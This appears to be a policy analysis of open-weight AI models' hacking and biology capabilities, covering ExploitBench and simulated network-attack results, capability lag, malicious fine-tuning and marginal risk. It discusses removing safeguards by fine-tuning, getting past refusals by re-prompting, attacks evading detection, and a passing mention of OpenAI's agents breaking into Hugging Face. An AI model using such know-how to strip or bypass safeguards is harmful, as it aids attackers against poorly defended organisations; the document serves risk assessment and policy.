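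|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench tasks with full code execution | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress in the network attack | Step 17 of 32 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | – | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The most serious outcome ExploitBench measures is full code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. The benchmark also gives credit for earlier stages, so Kimi K3 could score 32% without achieving full code execution on any of the 41 tasks. If we treat those tasks as a random sample of similar flaws, its true rate of full code execution could still be as high as 7%.

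The simulated attack, called The Last Ones, takes place on a corporate network of about 20 machines and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts and must have averaged about 15 steps in the other nine. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. But the one success shows that the model can sometimes carry out a long attack by itself, which no one would have expected from GLM-5.2's average of 11 steps.

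Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. An attacker has little reason to tamper with a model's refusals if it already attempts the work when asked. To measure the American models' full skill, the institutes switched off system-level safeguards that the public can't switch off. A criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi K3, despite its lower scores, than from a stronger model whose filters block him.

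He could also try to train Kimi K3 to do better. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained it mostly on answers from Claude, whose filters block advanced hacking requests. This is a guess, but if Kimi K3 scored poorly because its training data contained little hacking, somebody with the weights could train it on more. That might not be easy, since 264 practice challenges made no clear difference in the gpt-oss study. But gpt-oss failed mainly because of poor general working habits, and Kimi K3 may have different weaknesses.

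### A network without defenders

The Last Ones has no security staff or defensive software, and a model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. Its designers also built a route to the final target into the network. UK AISI and CAISI therefore conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems when someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

The results don't show how often defenders would have caught it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each step has an independent 5% chance of alerting someone who then stops the attack. The chance of completing 32 steps unnoticed is

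0.95³² = 19%

If the model would otherwise succeed 10% of the time, its success rate falls to about 2%. With a 2% chance of detection at each step, it falls only to about 5%. The real detection rate would depend on the company and on how conspicuously the model acts, and the institutes measured neither.

The simulation also lets an attacker retry after a failure without consequences, which raises the chance of success. An attacker with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A real company that noticed the first failed attempt might close the route before the attacker could try again.

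Even so, the test may not overstate the danger. The institutes did not penalise the model for noise, and it might work more quietly if its user told it to. A person could also take over where the model gets stuck. To test these possibilities, evaluators would have to add working defences to the simulation and compare a model working alone with a person using a model.

### How elicitation changes a score

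Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get a model's best performance. It includes choosing the wording of the instructions, the tools the model can use, the time it has, and any further training. Even small choices can often affect the result.

For its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai. The prompt tells the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level, and contains no mathematics. CAISI reports that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. On one set of problems, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% with the prompt, so a drop of five to ten percentage points would have raised its error rate from 2.2% to between 7% and 12%. CAISI does not say why the prompt helps. The model may reason better, or the grader may find its final answer more easily.

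Evaluators of dangerous skills rarely get this kind of help. Z.ai benefits from publishing the prompt that produces its best mathematics scores, but no developer publishes the best way to get its model to help with exploits or pathogens. Evaluators have to search for it themselves, and when a score is low they can't easily tell whether the model is weak or their search was poor.

The institutes' own figures vary for less obvious reasons. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's assessment of July 8 and 24% in the joint one two weeks later. The difference is nearly three times the standard error CAISI gave for the earlier score, so it probably isn't due to chance alone, and neither assessment explains it. CAISI also says its scores on a well-known programming benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, tools and computing budget.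 A gap of two or three points between models scored in separate assessments is therefore very weak evidence that one is more capable than the other.

### Why the result is not a maximum

Malicious fine-tuning is also a form of elicitation, and the evaluators' effort limits it in the same way. Evaluators can report only the best score among the methods they tried.

OpenAI lists several things it did not try. Its training data was fairly small and contained no real examples of attacks on flaws still unknown to the software's makers. It gave the model simple tools, though other researchers have improved results by dividing an attack among several cooperating copies. It also did not retrain gpt-oss on the hazardous documents it had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI did try several quite different ways of improving the hacking scores, and all of them fell short, so an attacker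 would probably need a substantially different idea, though the study can't rule out that one exists.

The assumed attacker also limits what the evaluation can show. METR notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider anyone with more resources than that attacker. One example it gives is a biology company that retrains gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and publishes the result. Such a company might have better data than OpenAI did, and no intention of helping an attacker.

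The estimate also becomes outdated as methods improve. OpenAI tested gpt-oss with the methods of 2025, but the weights will still be available when people have developed better methods. Nobody can recall the weights, so a later test can only measure a risk that people already face.

The *Model Card* presents the biology tests as an attempt to find gpt-oss's "upper-bound capabilities", but says that the hacking results probably represent "lower bounds". Both sets of results are lower bounds, because malicious fine-tuning shows that an attacker with a certain budget and set of methods could get the model to score at least this high on these tests.

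The estimate may still overstate what most attackers could do, because OpenAI has some of the best training software in the world and few criminals could match its work even with the same money. The study is therefore more reassuring about ordinary criminals than about governments. Evaluators with smaller budgets should also be slower to call a model harmless when their attempts fail.

Developers can allow for the remaining uncertainty by requiring a margin between the measured skill and the level they consider unacceptable. A score of zero on five simulated networks leaves much more room for error than a biology score close to that of o3. Outsiders would need to know what level the developer considers unacceptable to judge whether the margin is large enough.

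## Whether capability trends make weak safeguards a concern

A removable safeguard matters little if the model behind it can't do serious harm. People who worry about open-weight models argue that this is becoming less of a comfort every year. Their argument has five premises:

1. The best closed models can already do things that their developers consider dangerous.
2. Open-weight models catch up after some months.
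3. Anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards.
4. Other obstacles, such as expensive hardware or a lack of practical skill, won't prevent misuse.
5. The release gives attackers something they didn't already have.

The argument needs all five premises to be true. If each has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is only about 33%. Tampering tests strongly support the third premise for trained refusals, although filtering the training data may make an attacker's work harder. For hacking, there are often few safeguards to remove. When AISI tested two open models in July 2026, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking a few more times. The evidence for the other premises is more mixed, and it is stronger for hacking than for biology.

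### What developers treat as dangerous

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets danger levels for hacking as well as for biology. Roughly, a model is High if it removes a bottleneck that stops attackers from working at scale, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit serious flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, OpenAI first treated a model as High for hacking in February 2026. In *Path to Astra*, published that September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model.

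These labels are companies' own judgements. OpenAI applied the High label to GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution, so the label shows only that OpenAI couldn't rule out the danger, not that it had demonstrated it. There may also be a commercial motive. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, told Tom's Hardware (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*) that many safety concerns are sincere but that OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals. Rules that held back open-weight models would help both companies.

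However, the evidence on hacking doesn't depend on their claims. AISI says that two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023. Developers with the opposite commercial interest have also become cautious. In November 2026, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had reduced recent models' offensive hacking abilities. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' hacking ability, and soon their ability in biology, would become great enough to do real harm.

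His "soon" fits the evidence on biology. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI found that models matched its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and later exceeded it by up to 60%. But a model that answers questions well may still not be able to help a person succeed in a laboratory.

### How evaluators date the lag

Capability lag is the time by which open-weight models trail the best closed models on a given measure. A simple definition comes from yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. If an open model released on date D scores S, and a closed model first scored at least S on date T, then

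lag = D − T

The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' general capability index, matching GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. When GLM-5.2 came out, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. Open models may take more or less than 3.4 months to reach that score, because the lag only measures how much earlier a closed model reached 51.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated the general lag in May 2026. Its *Open-weight models* includes an October estimate of the lag in hacking. AISI and CAISI published their estimates in July.

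| Source | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Narrow hacking tasks | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2, over 7 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| CAISI | Hacking benchmarks combined | 4 months for GLM-5.2 |
| CAISI | All benchmarks combined | 6 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Epoch AI, May | General capability index | 4 months on average |
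| Epoch AI, October | Hacking capability index | 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 |

AISI puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2, the strongest open model it tested, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It gives more weight to the narrow tasks because it has far more of them than simulated networks. But only 8 of the 70 narrow tasks are at expert level, where the danger is greatest, so each one changes the success rate at that level by 12.5 percentage points. AISI also warns that its results do not support conclusions about capabilities other than hacking.

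Epoch instead took the best open model available on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It counted the open model as caught up if that model scored higher in at least 5% of simulated repetitions of the scoring. This rule is generous to open models, and the average lag rises from four months to six if the open model's actual score must be higher.

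The generous rule matters for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 on Epoch's index when it came out on April 20, 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on November 18, 2025, so by score alone Kimi was at least five months behind at release. But Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi runs from 148 to 159, so under the generous rule it may count as level with Gemini 3 Pro or a newer model. Open models trailed by an average of 8 points over the period, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. This is another reason to regard four months as a low estimate.

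Estimates of the lag at a model's release also tend to be shorter than daily averages. AISI and CAISI measured GLM-5.2's lag as of its release day. Epoch included the weeks when nobody released a better open model, during which the lag grows by a day every day. If a new open model came out every two months, each four months behind at release, the daily average would be five months.

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that it had narrowed for hacking, but Epoch's estimate rose slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months for early 2026. Epoch's October figure for hacking is at the upper end of AISI's range. A lag of four to eight months fits all these results, and the data don't justify a more precise estimate.

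### CAISI's capability scale

CAISI needed a common scale to compare models that had taken different tests. It used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. If model i has ability θᵢ and task j has difficulty δⱼ, the model's chance of success is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose ability θᵢ equals the task's difficulty δⱼ succeeds half the time. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e raised to the power θᵢ − δⱼ, so a fixed gain in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI rescales ability so that a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, as in chess ratings.

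| Chance of success | Odds | Odds after a gain of 400 points | New chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 10 to 99 | 9% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 10 to 9 | 53% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 90 to 1 | 99% |

The same gain matters most for tasks of middling difficulty, and even more when an attack has many steps. A model with a 50% chance of completing each of ten independent steps completes all ten about 0.1% of the time. If its chance at each step rises to 91%, it completes all ten 39% of the time. A gain that looks unremarkable on any one step can therefore take a model from almost never finishing a long attack to finishing it regularly.

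CAISI fitted its overall scale to the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. The scale gives each model a single ability score, which is a strong simplification because a model can be good at mathematics and poor at hacking. CAISI partly corrects for this with a separate scale for hacking, so GLM-5.2 can match GPT-5.2 overall and the newer Opus 4.6 in hacking.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the measured gap. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not. In CAISI's data, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0% on a public programming benchmark, but they scored 41.7% and 78.0% on a private one that CAISI wrote. If each benchmark is treated as one large task,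 the formula puts the models about 58 points apart on the public test and about 278 on the private one.

The tests involve different kinds of programming, so training towards the public test may not explain all of this. Private tests can also be unfair to open models if evaluators run the models through outside hosts that configure them badly. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 itself and reproduced Z.ai's published scores, so bad configuration is an unlikely explanation here.

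Open models can trail closed models by fewer months than before and still be further behind in ability. Suppose closed models gain 20 points a month and open models trail by six months, or 120 points. If closed models speed up to 40 points a month and the lag falls to four months, the gap grows to 160 points. The lag in months is how long defenders have to prepare, while the gap in points measures how much stronger the best closed models are at any moment. "Catching up" could refer to either, so policymakers who hear that open models are doing so should ask which is meant.

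### A projection and its assumptions

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High, on February 5, 2026. If open models lag by four to seven months, as AISI estimates, one of the same ability would arrive between June and September 2026. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on September 1, so an open model matching it would arrive between January and April 2027.

AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model released on June 16, at the start of the June window, performed comparably to GPT-5.3-Codex on narrow hacking tasks at all four levels of difficulty. It did less well on the simulated network, though Kimi K3 got further in July and completed the attack once. These results show that open models have reached the level at which OpenAI began to take precautions, but they don't establish that any open model is High under OpenAI's criteria, which AISI didn't apply.

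The January-to-April window is much less certain. AISI says its lag can't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. A lag of four to seven months would have open models matching those jumps between August and November, which allows an early check on the method. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, and in mid-October it was still the top open model on Epoch's hacking index. Counting back six to seven months from August puts it level with the closed models of January or February, before the jumps. Open models therefore seem to have missed at least the early part of the August-to-November window. If the lag has returned to ten months, the top of AISI's range for 2025, an open model of Astra's ability would arrive in July 2027.

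The arithmetic also holds only if somebody publishes the weights. Companies make that choice, and increasingly governments do too. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, and its draft could also restrict overseas deployment of "world-leading" language models. Chinese companies make most of the leading open models. If they stop publishing the weights of their best models, closed models will still improve, but the public may wait much longer for open equivalents.

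Evaluators who date the lag from the models as released may also err in the other direction, by overestimating how long a well-funded group would have to wait. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai used the same base model for GLM-5.3 as for GLM-5.2 and attributed every gain to further training of that base. This suggests that a model people had been downloading since June could be trained to perform considerably better than it did in July's tests. To get the same result, an attacker would need training data, software and computing power comparable to Z.ai's, which few have.

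### Hardware, money and practical skill

The largest open models don't run on a laptop, and very few individuals own data-centre processors like those CAISI used to run GLM-5.2. Renting computing power is easier. At developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus. A criminal who wants to avoid the developer's service would have to rent machines and set up the model himself, which probably costs more and takes some skill. These prices would deter a teenager more than a gang with income from ransom payments.

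The hardware barrier also weakens over time. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year. If this held for hacking, somebody with a good gaming computer could run a model as good at it as GPT-5.3-Codex by about February 2027. Epoch's finding concerned general performance, so hacking may take longer, but large hardware requirements seem to delay misuse more than prevent it.

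On October 29, 2026, Epoch described a more direct test of what an open model can do. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes security fixes in its public code before users receive the updated program. Anyone who can work out the flaw from the fix has a short time to attack people still using the old version. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Because the model worked from the fixes, the result doesn't show that it could discover such flaws unaided. But it wrote the exploits while trailing the best closed models by months. An attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the target, even if a better one exists.

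Ding and Anderson cite the security company CrowdStrike, which reported in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's open model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. The report shows that practical obstacles don't stop everyone from misusing open models. It doesn't show how many of the attacks would have failed without the model.

Practical skill is a much larger obstacle in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks modelled on producing a virus. One group could use mid-2025 language models, and the other had only ordinary internet resources. On the main outcome, 5.2% of the group with models completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% of the other group. The difference was not statistically significant.

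This trial is the best evidence that good answers don't automatically turn novices into competent laboratory workers, but it is limited because so few people in either group succeeded. A rough 95% interval for the models' effect runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so the models could have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though that difference wasn't significant either. The trial also can't show how much models help people with laboratory training, or how much models released since then would help novices.

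So the fourth premise is fairly strong for hacking, where a program can carry out most of the work, and weak for novices in biology, at least with 2025 models. A safeguard that fails on an exploit can give the attacker a finished tool, but a failure on a biology question may do less damage than the model's test scores suggest.

### Marginal risk

The fifth premise concerns how much risk a release adds. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed that anyone who claims an open model is dangerous should measure its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing technology. Their framework has six steps: identifying the threat, assessing the risk that exists without open models, assessing the defences that exist without them, looking for evidence that open models add to the risk, considering how easily society could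 defend itself against the added risk, and stating the uncertainties and assumptions. They found that research at the time was too incomplete to establish the marginal risk for many kinds of misuse.

In the Firefox example, the threat is a criminal who turns a published fix into an exploit. Skilled people could do this before GLM-5.3, and automatic updates already limit the damage. Comparing GLM-5.3's cost of $1,000 per exploit with the cost of hiring an expert or using an older open model would show what it adds. If an expert charged $20,000, GLM-5.3 would have cut the price by 95%, and many more criminals could afford an exploit, but it would have added little if an older model could do the same job for $1,500. Mozilla could reduce the added risk by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them.

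How much risk a model appears to add depends on the baseline. Hong and colleagues compared language models with the internet, which suits a question about language models in general. A company deciding whether to publish its weights should compare its model with the open models already available and with the help attackers can get from closed ones. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a related point in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (Hall). He doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable models from malicious people, since capable models are freely available from elsewhere.

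Stoica is right that one country's restraint achieves little if others publish equally capable models at the same time. But releases seldom coincide, and a release that others would soon have matched still brings the danger forward. Let h be the harm that attackers would do each month with the new capability and m the number of months until someone else would have published an equivalent. The release then adds roughly

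h × m

Releasing an open model a year before an equivalent would have arrived adds 24 times as much harm as releasing it half a month before. A developer whose open model is slightly ahead of its rivals can therefore reasonably call its marginal risk small, but that argument is much weaker for the first open model to cross a dangerous threshold. Developers also need an absolute limit on risk because a series of small increases can still reach a dangerous level, as OpenAI acknowledged with gpt-oss.

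In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) draws a different lesson from the spread of Chinese models and argues that the US government should make safer open-weight models a national priority. Businesses would benefit from having a safer model to choose, but attackers would still download whichever model helped them most. The proposal would therefore do more to prevent accidents and casual misuse than to stop determined criminals.

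### Defenders and the open letter

Defenders use open models too, and that benefit should be weighed against the risks. A group of technology companies argued this in a July 2026 open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter started with 25 signatories (Ergocun, 2026, *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*). CBS News later counted more than 70, including Google and Nvidia, and by August 3 there were over 270.

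The signatories, who include OpenAI, accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that altered copies are hard to trace. They oppose a ban because, they say, defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks. They also argue that closed models aren't safe by default, since thieves can steal them and outsiders can't inspect them, and that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or software to people who run open models, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

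Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 during the break-in by OpenAI's agents supports the argument about defence. The Next Web quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital can't.

Their disagreement is largely about speed, and the lag gives a way to express it. Suppose that defenders can use a new capability through closed models L months before attackers get it in an open one, and that they need d months to put a defence in place. They remain exposed for

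d − L months

or not at all if d is smaller than L. A software company that needs two months to find and repair its flaws is ready before an open model arrives five months later. A hospital that takes 18 months to replace its old equipment is exposed for 13. AISI makes the same case for acting early when it describes the lag as preparation time. This works only if defenders have access to the closed models and those models agree to help, and the closed models Hugging Face tried first did not.

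In biology, d may be several years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes this argument in a reply that Anthropic published a few days after the letter. He worries that a capable model could help someone use widely available materials to turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences would take years even in the best case. He also disputes the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thinks the opposite at least as likely. His worry about biology is plausible, but it assumes that models can get people past the practical difficulties that defeated most of Hong's novices, which nobody has shown yet.

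The signatories compare open models with open-source software, which became more secure because anyone could find its flaws and fix them. The comparison works for research, since most of what outsiders know about tampering comes from experiments on open weights. It works less well for repairs, because someone who runs a web server wants the corrected version and installs it, while someone who wants a model's help with a crime will keep the flawed version.

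Amodei and the signatories agree on more than the press coverage suggests. Amodei also opposes a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The signatories favour rigorous evaluation and red-teaming too, but want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for a product that its maker can withdraw after the first accident, but it suits open weights poorly because nobody can recall them after release.

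### What follows for safeguards

As models become more capable, the same weakness in a safeguard allows more harm. Suppose a model helps with 5% of malicious requests, and attackers who get its help succeed 2% of the time. If a more capable successor raises their success rate to 20%, helping with the same 5% of requests leads to ten times as many successful attacks. The developer would have to cut the 5% to 0.5% to keep the number of successful attacks unchanged. A refusal rate that was acceptable for last year's model may therefore be too low for this year's.

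Better refusals would protect a large number of conversations. Hall cites a Mozilla report that in August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, were Chinese open-weight models. People who use hosted models can usually only prompt them, not change their weights.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not stop people who run a copy with the safeguards removed. In an invented example, 1,000 people try to misuse a model. 900 of them only write prompts for the original, and 100 have a copy without safeguards. If the original helps a fifth of the prompt-writers, 280 people get help: 180 prompt-writers and all 100 with the altered copy. If the developer then improves refusals until only 1% of the prompt-writers succeed, the total falls to 109. That is a real improvement, but further work on refusals cannot bring the total below 100, and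 the people with altered copies probably include the most serious attackers. As the model becomes more capable, those 100 people become more dangerous, however well the original refuses.

Developers can reduce that number only by changing what they release or when they release it. Before publishing GLM-5.3's weights, Z.ai warned organisations about flaws in their systems, giving some defenders time to act. Alibaba did not release its flagship's weights. This is the most reliable method, but it also deprives defenders of the model. Tencent reduced the hacking capabilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

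How long such a reduction lasts depends on how the developer achieved it. If Tencent left hacking material out of the training data, an attacker would have to supply it. If Tencent trained a finished model to perform badly at hacking, a modest amount of further training might restore the skill, as it has with other defences added after training. Both methods could produce the same low score on a hacking benchmark, so evaluators would need a tampering test to tell them apart.
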